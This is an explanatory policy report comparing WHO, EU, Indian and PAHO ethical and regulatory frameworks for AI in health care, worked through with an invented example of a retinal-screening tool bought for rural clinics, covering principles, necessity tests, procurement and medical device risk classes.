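# Ethical frameworks for AI in global health: what the WHO, the EU and national governments ask of developers and health ministries

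## The texts compared, their authors and their legal force

Artificial intelligence (AI) for health means the use, in medicine and public health, of software that learns from data how to carry out a task, without a programmer having to write out every step. This is essentially the definition used by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. It covers tools that read scans, predict which patients will fall ill, help find new drugs, plan staffing and supplies, or detect the first signs of an epidemic. Some are already part of ordinary care. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI, 2026), doctors on eSanjeevani, India's public telemedicine service, have held more than 282 million consultations since April 2023 in which AI suggested possible diagnoses.

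WHO, the European Union and India have each published texts on how developers and health ministries should handle AI. WHO's guidance, published in June 2021, addresses every country. The EU issued voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019 and followed them with a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. India's medical research council issued ethical guidelines in 2023, and its health ministry added SAHI in February 2026. These texts share much of their vocabulary but differ in legal force. Most are advice that can be ignored without breaking the law, but violating the AI Act can lead to a fine of millions of euros.

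An invented example illustrates the difference. A company has built a tool that detects signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels there, and people can lose sight before they notice anything wrong, although treatment works well when it starts early. The company trained its tool on photographs from large city hospitals and already sells it in the EU. A health ministry wants to buy it for rural clinics that have a nurse and a camera but no eye doctor. The nurse takes the photograph, the tool sorts the patient into "refer" or "come back next year", and referred patients travel to the district hospital. The company is the developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider". The ministry is the deployer because it puts the tool to use through its clinics. In India, health workers who are not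 eye specialists already screen for diabetic eye disease with a similar tool, MadhuNetrAI. The example doesn't specify the ministry's country, because what the ministry and the company must do depends on it.

### The WHO guidance of 2021

WHO's director-general convened an expert group on AI in September 2019, according to WHO's page on the group, and the group's main report, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, came out in June 2021. A year later, a focus group that WHO ran with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards, adopted the text and reissued it. The ITU edition, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), gives the number of experts as 20 but lists 21 members. They were ethicists, lawyers, computer scientists and public health researchers from Uganda, Tunisia, Jordan,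 South Africa, India, China and Chile as well as Europe and North America. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group together, and Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer.

Companies took part without being members of the expert group. Speakers from Google and the Chinese technology firm Tencent presented to the experts, the drugmaker Takeda sent an observer, and someone from the symptom-checker company Ada Health reviewed a draft. WHO describes the group as including people from ministries of health, but the closest match on the 2021 list is the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government research body. This is a little odd, since health ministries are the guidance's primary readers. The experts also wrote for other government agencies, regulators, people who use AI in care, and those who design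 and finance it.

Their reason for writing was a gap. They found no comprehensive international guidance on AI for health that rested on ethics and human rights, and most countries had no law of their own on the matter. They also hoped to head off a proliferation of contradictory guidelines. Their answer was six principles:

- protect human autonomy;
- serve people's well-being and safety, and the public interest;
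- make AI transparent, explainable and intelligible;
- see that somebody is responsible and accountable for it;
- make it inclusive and equitable;
- keep it responsive and sustainable.

The headings cover more than their names suggest. Autonomy means that people stay in control of medical decisions, but the experts also put privacy and informed consent under it. Accountability includes "human warranty", which means that patients and clinicians evaluate a tool both during its development and once it is in use. Equity covers bias against groups within a country and whether poorer countries get the technology at all. Responsiveness means that designers, developers and users should keep assessing a tool in actual use. Sustainability covers energy consumption and the training of health workers whose jobs AI may change or remove.

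These principles are too general to guide a ministry's daily work, so the experts added an annex with separate advice for developers, health ministries and care providers. The advice for developers covers a tool's design, development, deployment and later improvement. The advice for ministries covers protecting patients, preparing for the introduction of AI, and dealing with ethical and legal problems, including those involving human rights. Hospitals and other care providers get three questions: whether the technology is necessary and appropriate, whether the setting is right for it, and whether a health worker should use it. The experts offered this advice only as a starting point for local discussion.

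A ministry that ignores the WHO guidance faces no formal consequences. WHO's member states have adopted binding treaties and regulations through the organisation, for tobacco and for outbreaks of disease, but this guidance is neither a treaty nor a regulation. The ITU labelled its own edition "informative" and placed mandatory provisions outside its scope. No inspector checks whether a country follows the six principles, and there is no procedure for complaining if it does not. Where the guidance works, it does so because others borrow from it, such as ministries writing strategies, funders drawing up conditions and ethics committees looking for a checklist.

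WHO has since published supplements with the same advisory status. The main ones are a document on regulatory considerations (October 2023) and guidance on large multi-modal models (January 2024). These general-purpose models can take in text, images and other data, and they underlie chatbots. The same expert group guided the second document.

### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The European text is older than WHO's and is not specific to medicine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published the guidelines first, on 8 April 2019. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group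 on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, stresses that the group was independent. The guidelines are therefore the experts' advice to the Commission and the public, and the Commission did not write them. The group had 52 members from universities, civil society and industry, including companies such as Google and IBM, which did not have seats at WHO.

For this group, AI deserves trust if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and the guidelines deal with the second and third of these. The argument descends in steps from the abstract to the practical. At the top stand four ethical principles, which the experts drew from the fundamental rights in EU law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. From these the group derived seven requirements:

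- human agency and oversight, so that people can make their own choices and step in;
- technical robustness and safety, which includes resistance to attack;
- privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of data as well as access to it;
- transparency, down to telling people that they are dealing with an AI system;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, with access for people with disabilities;
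- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability, with audits and a way to seek redress.

The requirements are followed by an assessment list, a long set of questions that developers and deployers can ask about their own systems. The group tested a first version with companies and public bodies and published the final one in July 2020. The company with the retinal tool could work through the list in a few days. It would find good questions on oversight and data, but no chapter on health and nothing on clinical trials or what a ministry should do before buying a system. The experts wrote the list for any AI system and left each sector to add its own details. Using the list is voluntary, as is following the rest of the guidelines.

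In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission compared the seven requirements of 2019 with existing law. It found that the law reflected some of them, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission proposed a regulation in April 2021, the member states gave their final approval in May 2024, and Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act, entered into force that August, with duties that take effect in stages. Its strictest duties fall on high-risk systems, those whose failure could do serious harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Several of these duties closely match the 2019 requirements, including those on human oversight, transparency, data quality, and accuracy and robustness. For high-risk systems, environmental well-being, another of the seven requirements, remains largely a matter for voluntary codes of conduct.

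The legislators also acknowledged the influence of the 2019 guidelines in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that explain its purpose. *Recital 27* lists the guidelines' seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles", and it presents the guidelines without prejudice to the Act's binding rules. Under recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account (European Commission, *Recital 7*). Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A judge deciding how much "human oversight" a screening tool needs could therefore consult the guidelines, even though they were written as voluntary advice.

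The consequences of ignoring the Act are much more serious. A company that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Authorities can also order a product off the market. The Act puts duties on deployers too, including public ones, but each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. A health ministry in one EU country could therefore be fined for a breach that would bring no fine in another.

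The Act binds the company that makes the retinal tool for what it sells to European clinics. If a ministry in Africa or South Asia buys the tool and nobody in the EU uses the results, the Act does not protect the patients there. They may still benefit if the company finds it cheaper to keep one version of the tool and one set of documents for all its customers. The company may not do this, so a ministry that relies on it should ask which version it is buying.

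Other EU laws matter as much for a medical tool, and some are older. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 determines whether diagnostic software may go on sale. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, including health records. The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 opens health records to research and AI development under set conditions, and the new Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product whose maker can owe compensation. Each of these laws imposes an enforceable duty where WHO could only make a recommendation, though none is an ethics text.

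### India's guidelines and strategy

India has no AI act, and its government does not currently want one. The country's framework consists of three non-binding documents that rest on a few statutes.

The oldest of the three belongs to medical research. The ICMR's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) came from the AI cell that the council runs with the government's Department of Health Research, under M. Vishnu Vardhana Rao, a statistician who headed both the cell and the council's institute of medical statistics. They appeared in March 2023. ICMR addresses them to everybody with a part in health AI research, from the people who create a tool to clinicians, ethics committees, sponsors and funders, and calls them a living document that it will update. Besides principles they contain sections on ethics review, informed consent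 and the governance of AI in use. The principles number ten:

- autonomy;
- safety and risk minimisation;
- trustworthiness;
- data privacy;
- accountability and liability;
- optimisation of data quality;
- accessibility, equity and inclusiveness;
- collaboration;
- non-discrimination and fairness;
- validity.

Some of these principles are more concrete than their names suggest. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *ICMR Releases Ethical Guidelines for AI in Healthcare and Biomedical research* (2023), autonomy requires that patients be able to refuse the AI altogether. The guidelines also have more force than their advisory status implies, at least in research. To study its retinal tool on patients in an Indian hospital, the company must go to the hospital's ethics committee, and a committee that follows ICMR can send the plan back. That review no longer applies once the study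 is over and the ministry is buying a product.

The second document covers the whole economy. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, based on a draft by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The guidelines conclude that existing laws can deal with most risks from AI and that India has no immediate need for a separate statute. They also set out seven "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short rules meant to be memorised. These principles, which now guide health AI in India, first appeared three months earlier in a report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

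SAHI, the third document, is the only one of the three that is a health care strategy as such. India's health ministry formed a committee for it on 8 January 2026 and launched the result forty days later, on 17 February, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, alongside BODH, a platform for testing health AI before use. The EU's experts took most of a year over their guidelines and WHO's took almost two years, though some of SAHI's drafting may well have begun before January. The Indian committee consulted state governments, clinicians, start-ups and civil society, with events that the governments of Andhra Pradesh and Meghalaya, Ashoka University and IIT Bombay helped to host. The text still shows signs of haste, such as a missing verb in Recommendation 14, on standards for exchanging records.

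The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare adapted the seven sutras into principles for health and printed both versions. The health versions of "Trust is the foundation" and "People first" are firmer, replacing human oversight with humans who "must always remain in control". "Fairness and equity" adds the aim of reducing health inequities. Other principles are weaker in the health version. "Accountability" places accountability with people according to their function but omits the enforcement of regulations, which the general version includes. "Understandable by design" keeps the user as an audience but drops the regulator. "Safety, resilience and sustainability" keeps its title but drops the requirement that systems be environmentally sustainable. "Innovation over restraint" repeats the general version's key sentence, which says that, all other things being equal, "responsible innovation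 should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", and adds only that innovation should aim for the most benefit with less potential for harm.

SAHI sets out five pillars below the sutras, with 32 recommendations between them: eight on governance, regulation and trust; seven on health data and digital infrastructure; seven on workforce and institutional capacity; six on research and evidence; and four on what the ministry calls ecosystem enablement and global leadership, which includes public procurement. Recommendation 1 is the only one that uses the word "must". Under it, developers' tools must be classified by their likelihood of doing harm, with obligations to match. The committee had looked at models abroad, including the EU's risk-based law, the flexible guidance of American regulators and the principles of Singapore and Canada. The EU's influence is visible in SAHI's glossary, which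 defines risk classification by potential harm to "health, safety or fundamental rights", a phrase from the AI Act. But the committee did not adopt the legal force that makes the EU's classes binding.

The ministry openly describes SAHI as a "guiding and enabling framework rather than a prescriptive or centralised mandate", and the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), a government backgrounder, calls it "recommendatory". Part of the reason is that India's constitution makes the states responsible for health. Private providers also deliver most of the care, so few organisations would be obliged to follow a central ministry's orders. But the recommendations could still have been more specific. They set no dates and don't name the body responsible for each one, so an official in a state health department could not learn from SAHI who should classify the retinal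 tool.

India's binding rules for health AI are separate from SAHI, its national strategy. The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 determine whether diagnostic software may be sold, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs patients' data. The National Health Authority, which runs India's digital health network, has its own data policy for the hospitals and companies that join. Breaking any of these rules has consequences, while departing from SAHI has none unless a state writes parts of it into its contracts. That is probably the most useful thing a ministry can do with the strategy, since a clause in a purchase agreement binds the company whatever the legal status of its source.

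### The people behind the texts

SAHI's committee had 13 members. Sunil Kumar Barnwal, chief executive of the National Health Authority, chaired it. Six others came from government or its agencies: three senior officials of the health ministry and the digital health mission; a consultant at the planning body NITI Aayog; Mona Duggal, who directs ICMR's institute for digital health; and Rajeev Raghuvanshi, the Drug Controller General, who heads the regulator that enforces the binding rules on medical devices. Ravindran, the chairman from the 2025 guidelines, was one of two academics. Three members came from the private sector: Harsh Dhand of Google; Ameera Shah, who heads the Metropolis chain of diagnostic laboratories and the industry association NATHEALTH; and the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan. The remaining member was Karthik Adapa, regional adviser on digital health at WHO's South-East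 Asia office.

Google sells health AI and Metropolis is a likely buyer of it. Neither fact shows that the strategy favours them, and people who build and use such tools know things that officials do not. It is harder to defend who was left off the committee. Patients had no organisation of their own on it, and no state government had a member, although the states will have to carry out most of what the committee recommended. Both could speak at the consultations, but that gave them less influence than helping to draft the strategy would have.

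The Indian and WHO texts also share authors. Majumder, who chaired WHO's expert group with Vayena, is an Indian geneticist. Roli Mathur of ICMR was a member of the same group two years before her institution issued its own guidelines, and Vasantha Muthuswamy, a retired ICMR official, spoke at its meetings. WHO later contributed to India's work as well. Adapa had a seat on the committee, and WHO's regional office gave SAHI technical support, as did the Gates Foundation and the Koita Foundation, an Indian charity. At the summit in February 2026, the Indian government and WHO published a joint collection of case studies on AI in health. Catharina Boehm, the officer in charge of the regional office, based her remarks there on WHO's six principles, according to the Press Information Bureau.

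This affects how much weight to give to agreement between the texts. When WHO and ICMR both put autonomy first, it is to some extent the same circle of people reaching the same view twice. The agreement between WHO and the EU experts is better evidence, since the EU group worked earlier and for a different purpose, though WHO surveyed the existing sets of principles before writing its own. SAHI had the closest institutional ties to WHO, but its principles came from the central bank and the technology ministry and fit WHO's list least well.

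### The principles side by side

The table compares WHO's six principles with the EU group's seven requirements, ICMR's ten principles and the seven sutras as SAHI adapts them for health. It uses the EU requirements rather than the four broader principles behind them because the AI Act refers to the requirements. A dash means that the text has no separate heading for that principle.

| Subject | WHO guidance | EU guidelines | ICMR guidelines | SAHI |
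|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Protect human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | People first |
| Safety and performance | Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and risk minimisation; validity | Safety, resilience and sustainability |
| Privacy and data | — (privacy comes under autonomy) | Privacy and data governance | Data privacy; optimisation of data quality | — |
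| Openness | Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Transparency | — (trustworthiness comes nearest) | Understandable by design |
| Responsibility | Foster responsibility and accountability | Accountability | Accountability and liability | Accountability |
| Equity | Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accessibility, equity and inclusiveness; non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and equity |
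| Society and environment | Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable | Societal and environmental well-being | — | — (only the word "sustainability" remains) |
| Trust | — | — (the aim of the whole text) | Trustworthiness | Trust is the foundation |
| Collaboration | — | — | Collaboration | — |
| Preference for innovation | — | — | — | Innovation over restraint |

Only four rows are full: human control, safety, responsibility and equity. Even in these rows, the match is partly just in the wording. ICMR's principle of autonomy lets patients refuse the use of AI. SAHI's "People first" is mainly about human judgment in general, and a doctor's judgment would satisfy it. A clinic could fully comply with SAHI's principle by having a doctor confirm every result from the retinal tool, yet still violate ICMR's by never telling patients that software had read their photographs.

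SAHI has no sutra on privacy, but that dash matters less than it seems to, because the strategy devotes a whole pillar to data and the data protection statute applies whatever the strategy contains. SAHI also omits the environment, which is a real omission, though a small one for a tool that reads photographs.

The texts differ in the last row. WHO's experts warned against "techno-optimism", by which they meant reaching for technology first whenever a health problem is complex, and none of their principles favours adoption. The Indian sutra does favour it, "all other things being equal". Its defenders can argue that this condition limits the rule to breaking ties, and that a tool with a known danger is not equal to one without. They can add that caution also does harm, since people in a district without an eye doctor go blind while the ministry waits for a better study. But ministries seldom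 face a tie between two things they know. More often they have a tool with good results from somewhere else and no results from their own clinics. Under a preference for innovation, the lack of local results is a reason to start and learn along the way, while under WHO's approach it is a reason to find out first whether the tool works there.

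## Whether to use AI at all, and who should benefit

WHO's experts ask ministries to find out first whether AI is necessary and appropriate, and to use it only where it is. A ministry that follows this advice identifies the problem patients face, lists possible solutions, and chooses AI only if it does better than the alternatives. In the edition of their guidance that the ITU reissued, whether to use AI is the first question in the chapter on ethical challenges, before privacy, bias and liability, and a later section covers it for governments.

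A workable reading of "necessary" is that nothing else the ministry could realistically do would help patients as much for the same money. The literal reading would rule out almost every tool, since people with enough training and time can read a retinal photograph without software. This is why the experts want ministries to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI with that of older methods. For the retinal tool, the older methods are technicians trained to grade photographs, a city eye doctor who reads them over the internet, and a visiting team that examines patients in person. Besides the licence fee, the ministry pays for cameras, repairs, a network connection, the nurse's time and the journeys of patients whom the tool refers without need. The cost for each person who keeps their sight therefore matters more than the price per photograph, which is a poor guide to it.

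The experts also want an impact assessment before a ministry introduces a system, covering ethics, human rights, safety and data protection. They ask governments to require these assessments from public agencies and companies, have them independently audited, and publish the results. The independent audit is probably the most valuable of these demands, because the officials who assess a tool are often the ones who proposed it, and a ministry that has already announced a project has little wish to find fault with it.

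The experts warned that enthusiasm for AI could draw money and attention away from proven but underfunded care, above all in low- and middle-income countries. In the retinal example, that care could be insulin, blood pressure tablets or an eye surgeon's salary. Ministries sometimes point out, fairly, that the money comes from a donor who will pay only for AI. But even a free tool takes up nurses' hours, and the ministry inherits the running costs when the grant ends.

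Two projects show how WHO's test can give different results. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum held in Cape Town in November 2022, with 87 participants from 31 countries. The participants thought AI well suited to a project in Zambia, where software recognises the shape of a patient's ear to link the person to the right electronic record. They had doubts about a hospital in India that used AI to improve handwashing, where people gamed the algorithm. Matching a person to a record is a narrow recognition task, while handwashing depends on workload, supplies and habit, which a camera does not change. The forum is not independent support for WHO's test, because WHO organised it and Vayena, co-chair of WHO's expert group, gave the keynote. Participants also worried that research ethics committees in some countries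 have little power to ask whether a project should use AI at all.

### Treatment and access

Under WHO's principle on well-being and safety, a diagnosis can itself do harm when AI warns people of an illness for which they can find no suitable or affordable care. WHO's experts advised ministries to handle such systems carefully, weigh the harm against any duty to tell people about a finding, and protect patients from stigma. They did not forbid these systems, and one reason not to is that someone who learns their sight is failing can plan for it or look for care elsewhere.

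Screening calls for a stricter rule. A nurse who photographs the eyes of everyone with diabetes is looking for illness in people who feel well, and the ministry that sent her owes follow-up care to anyone with a bad result. WHO published Wilson and Jungner's ten criteria for screening programmes in 1968, and one of them is that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. The same reasoning applies to predictions. The ITU edition has a box on a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in Argentina. A girl the system identifies needs contraception, schooling and perhaps protection from abuse, and the authorities could offer her all of these without the prediction.

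To meet WHO's principle of equity, the experts want developers to allow for different languages, abilities and ways of communicating, and to design for clinics in poorer countries as well as hospitals in rich ones. They are concerned about the digital divide, the gap between groups and between countries in access to digital technology and the ability to use it. AI tools can widen this gap in ordinary ways. If the retinal tool sends each photograph to a distant server, it fails in a clinic whose connection drops every afternoon. If it works only with one expensive camera, the ministry will put it only in clinics that can maintain that camera. If it prints its advice in English, the nurse has to translate a referral and persuade a farmer to lose two days' work to follow it.

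All of this tends to push a new tool towards the clinics that need it least. A ministry under pressure to show results will start where the power and the network are reliable, and its count of patients screened will rise quickly while the remotest villages get nothing. It can guard against this by choosing the first sites by need and counting results by district. Similarly, India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare intends to judge its strategy, SAHI, by how benefits and risks fall across population groups as well as by totals. In Recommendation 5, it asks for an assessment of possible inequity in the design, evaluation and deployment of high-impact tools. However, neither SAHI nor its recommendations make treatment a condition of screening.

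### India's preference for innovation

SAHI's sutra "Innovation over Restraint" favours innovation only "all other things being equal", so an official could accept it and still refuse a tool. But it doesn't explain how to decide whether other things are equal. The obvious way is to compare the tool with older methods, as WHO asks.

SAHI says that decisions made at the problem-definition stage of an AI system's life determine whether its use is "appropriate and proportionate", but none of its 32 recommendations requires anyone to consider whether to use AI at all. The closest is Recommendation 19, which would give health departments their own AI units to choose uses and assess tools. A unit dedicated to AI is probably less likely than others to advise a district to hire two technicians instead.

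The committee is more critical of current procurement practice. It warns that fragmented, opaque or narrowly cost-driven buying leads to stopgap products and to dependence on a single vendor whom the buyer can no longer afford to leave. It wants the state to act as a steward of the market, buying for outcomes and insisting that tools work with existing digital health systems. Under Recommendation 29, public buyers should prioritise innovation, intended outcomes, existing needs, system safety and interoperability. All of these except innovation, which is listed first, would fit easily in the WHO guidance. If a state scores bids partly on innovation, an AI company gains points over a rival that offers to train graders, regardless of how much either would help patients.

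SAHI's best contribution to this question is its advice on pilots. According to the ministry, many AI projects never get beyond the pilot stage because the route to adoption is unclear, public institutions are wary of risk, and nobody has defined the grounds for continuing or stopping. It recommends tying every pilot to criteria for "progression, modification, or discontinuation", based on safety, performance, usability and system readiness. This lets a ministry start a pilot before it knows whether the tool is worth using. The criteria need to be written before the launch, because once a minister has opened the programme and nurses have been trained, almost any result will seem to justify continuing. WHO's experts also expected some tools to fail, and their principle of responsiveness allows for ending the use of a tool that does not work.

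SAHI's list of criteria omits cost compared with other methods and what happens to patients afterwards. A retinal pilot could be safe, accurate and easy for nurses to use in clinics with good cameras, but still be worse value for money than a weekly visit from an eye doctor. States can add both criteria because the list is not binding.

### Limits and trade-offs in the EU

The European experts of 2019 expected their seven requirements to conflict, for example when a more accurate system is harder to explain. They asked developers and deployers to identify the interests at stake, weigh the risk to fundamental rights, and document the choice. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they wrote, the system "should not proceed in that form". They also recommended a fundamental rights impact assessment before development begins for any system that might put those rights at risk.

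This rule can stop a project, but it applies once someone has already decided to build or buy an AI system and the experts are asking whether they can do it acceptably. The words "in that form" also suggest a redesign. A company could settle every trade-off in the retinal tool in good conscience without anyone asking whether the district needs it.

The AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Few of these practices are likely in a clinic, though some are relevant to health care. Nobody may use AI to exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way that does them significant harm. Authorities may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, for example by moving patients down a hospital waiting list for unpaid rent. Employers and schools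 may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Outside the banned list, the closest thing in the Act to WHO's impact assessment is Article 27. It obliges public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. Insurers that use AI to price life and health cover, and lenders that use it to score credit, have the same duty. The deployer has to describe:

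- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then reports the result to the national authority that supervises the market, and updates the assessment when the facts change. The deployer can build on any data protection impact assessment it has already done under the GDPR.

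A system can be high-risk under the Act because it belongs to a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's third annex. Article 27 covers only systems on the list, and not quite all of those. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health services and AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not diagnostic software as such. A ministry in the EU would therefore probably not have to assess how the retinal tool, which affects whether people go blind, affects fundamental rights, but it would have to do so for a program that checks entitlement to free spectacles.

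Neither the Act nor the 2019 guidelines settle whether a health system should spend money on a tool. The EU's treaties leave the organisation of health care and the allocation of its resources to the member states, most of which rely on health technology assessment, a formal comparison of a new treatment or device with existing care. Since January 2025 the member states have jointly assessed the clinical evidence for some medicines and selected high-risk devices under a separate EU regulation. Cost, ethics and the effect on hospitals remain national matters. Europeans therefore have a kind of necessity test outside their AI texts, though its strength varies by country. A ministry elsewhere that buys the same product because of its EU approval does not get such an assessment with it, since the approval allows the company to sell the tool in Europe but does not establish that a rural district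 should pay for it.

### AI-GUARD, a test on paper

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which also serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, has made the most detailed attempt to give ministries a procedure. Its *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), developed with the Inter-American Development Bank, is a questionnaire for ministries, public health agencies and hospitals to complete before they buy, build or expand an AI system. The tool is advisory and does not grant or withhold approval.

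The assessment begins with seven multiple-choice questions, which should take about five minutes. Higher scores mean that a project needs closer attention. One question is why the project needs AI. The answers range from "conventional digital tools are insufficient", which scores 1, to AI "without clear comparative justification", which scores 4. A proposal that comes mainly from a donor or vendor scores 3. The answers to the seven questions place the project in one of three tiers: everyday office use, tools that support a health programme, and high-impact systems. Diagnostic AI and anything that affects underserved people belong in the third tier, and in case of doubt the higher tier applies.

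A third-tier project then goes through a longer checklist on governance, human control, bias and readiness. People outside the project team must do the review and declare any conflicts of interest. PAHO also asks for an estimate of running costs over 24 months and a named source of funds, which is a good defence against the donor's gift that becomes a burden. To proceed, the project needs at least 70 out of 100 for public health value, for the institution's readiness and for protection against bias. Five failings lead to "reconsider / redesign" whatever the scores:

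- no results for different groups of patients;
- no external or independent validation;
- no working way for a person to override the system;
- no senior owner within the institution;
- no plan for continuous monitoring.

A favourable assessment of a third-tier system expires after twelve months, or sooner if the model changes or the programme expands to new areas.

The retinal tool goes straight to the third tier because it influences diagnosis and serves people with little access to care. If the company has results only for its city patients as a whole, the lack of a breakdown by age, sex or region is the first failing on the list, and it stops the purchase. This is a better outcome than many ministries would reach by themselves.

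AI-GUARD is better at assessing whether a project is ready than whether it needs AI. The score for why the project needs AI feeds into an average that PAHO calls "Strategic Value", but high scores signal concern, so a weaker case for AI raises the average. A project with no defined objective, no justification for AI and a plan to build the model in-house scores 4 on all three questions, which the table classifies as high strategic value. PAHO does warn against reading the averages mechanically, and elsewhere treats vague objectives as a sign of limited value. The later score for public health value covers the clarity of the problem, measurable outcomes, fit with strategy, expected impact and sustainability, but includes no comparison with an approach without AI. No scored question covers whether patients can get treatment after a diagnosis. A ministry that adopts AI-GUARD should also ask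 what the same money would achieve without AI and where patients will get treatment, and count a bad answer to either as a sixth failing.

### Delay where there are no specialists

A necessity test has drawbacks too. Waiting mainly harms districts where the alternative to a mediocre tool is no examination at all, and that harm is the best argument for India's sutra. Rich countries can wait more safely because their patients have doctors in the meantime. Software also improves quickly, so by the end of a two-year study the company may no longer sell the version that was tested.

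Some evidence from India supports this view. According to India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, the AI tool Cough Against TB has helped screen more than 160,000 people for tuberculosis of the lungs and improved case detection by 12 to 16 per cent. The national tuberculosis programme provides the drugs free, so each extra patient the tool finds can start treatment. If the government had spent another two years deciding whether AI was strictly necessary, some of these patients would have gone on infecting their families.

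The test itself need not take long. PAHO estimates 25 to 35 minutes for the third-tier checklist. Collecting results from comparable patients, naming a responsible official and planning the monitoring take months, but a ministry that skips this work before the launch will have to do it afterwards, with patients already in the programme. A weak tool can also be worse than none. If the software wrongly tells a woman to come back next year, she may ignore blurred vision that would otherwise have sent her to a hospital.

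The more important reply is that where there is no specialist to read the photograph, there is often none to treat the eye, and software helps only with the reading. Tuberculosis in India was a favourable case because treatment was ready and finding patients was the hard part. The objection is therefore strongest where detection limits care, and there a ministry should do a short assessment and move quickly to a pilot. Where treatment limits care, finding patients faster mainly makes the queue longer, and patients lose little by waiting for a proper comparison.

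### A district with no eye surgeon

Suppose the rural district has 8,000 people with diabetes, of whom 500 soon need laser treatment, eye injections or, in advanced cases, surgery to save their sight. The district hospital has no eye surgeon, and the surgeon in the next district can take 150 more patients a year. A city hospital has offered to have its staff read 3,000 retinal photographs a year, which would find roughly 190 of the 500, while the retinal tool could screen all 8,000 people.

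If the district is in the EU, the company has its approval and the ministry may buy. The purchase involves no banned practice, and Article 27 probably does not apply. If the ministry chooses to follow the 2019 guidelines, it would document the trade-off between early warnings and warnings that bring no benefit. National assessors decide whether the purchase makes sense, if they assess this kind of software.

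An Indian state that follows SAHI could start a pilot at once in a few clinics. The result would depend largely on how the state defines "system readiness". If that means trained nurses and working cameras, the pilot will pass and the state will expand it, adding hundreds of patients to a list for 150 places. The state could instead decide to stop the pilot unless, say, 80 of every 100 patients with an urgent referral see an eye surgeon within three months. Under that rule, the pilot would probably fail in its first year, which would show that the state needs to pay for more surgery.

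Under WHO's test the ministry would not buy the tool yet. The city hospital's readers already find more patients than the surgeon can treat, so at first the tool would not increase the number of eyes treated. It could still help people with early damage, who can slow it by controlling their blood sugar and blood pressure with a rural clinic's help. Screening everyone would also let the surgeon start with the worst of the 500 instead of the worst of the 190, but only if someone grades the severity, because this tool sorts patients only into "refer" and "come back next year". The ministry would do better to accept the city hospital's offer first and spend the licence money on surgeon's sessions and transport to the next district. Once the surgeon can treat more patients than the human readers find, the tool could increase the number of eyes treated.

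## Risk classes and approval before use

If the ministry still wants the retinal tool after paying for surgery and transport, it has to find out whether the company may lawfully supply it. Where a device regulator exists, the answer usually depends first on the device's risk class. The more harm a device could do if it failed, the more outside review it needs before use on patients. Regulators assign the class largely by intended purpose, meaning the use the company declares in its instructions and advertising. This gives the company some influence over the class, since "helps the nurse decide whom to refer" sounds less risky than "diagnoses diabetic eye disease". These rules mostly don't cover software whose maker declares no medical purpose, such as a general chatbot.

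### Device classes and notified bodies in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III for the highest risk. Rule 11 of Annex VIII covers software. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if a decision based on it could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in III if the decision could cause death or irreversible decline. Rule 11 leaves little medical software in class I.

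Read literally, the rule could put the retinal tool in class III, because a missed case can end in permanent blindness. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, bases the class on how much a decision depends on the software and how serious the patient's condition is. Under that guidance, a tool that diagnoses a serious but not immediately critical illness falls in the lower class IIb. A mistake would do the most harm to patients the tool sends home for a year, and no doctor examines them. This weakens the argument the company might make for class IIa, that a doctor at the district hospital examines everyone the tool refers.

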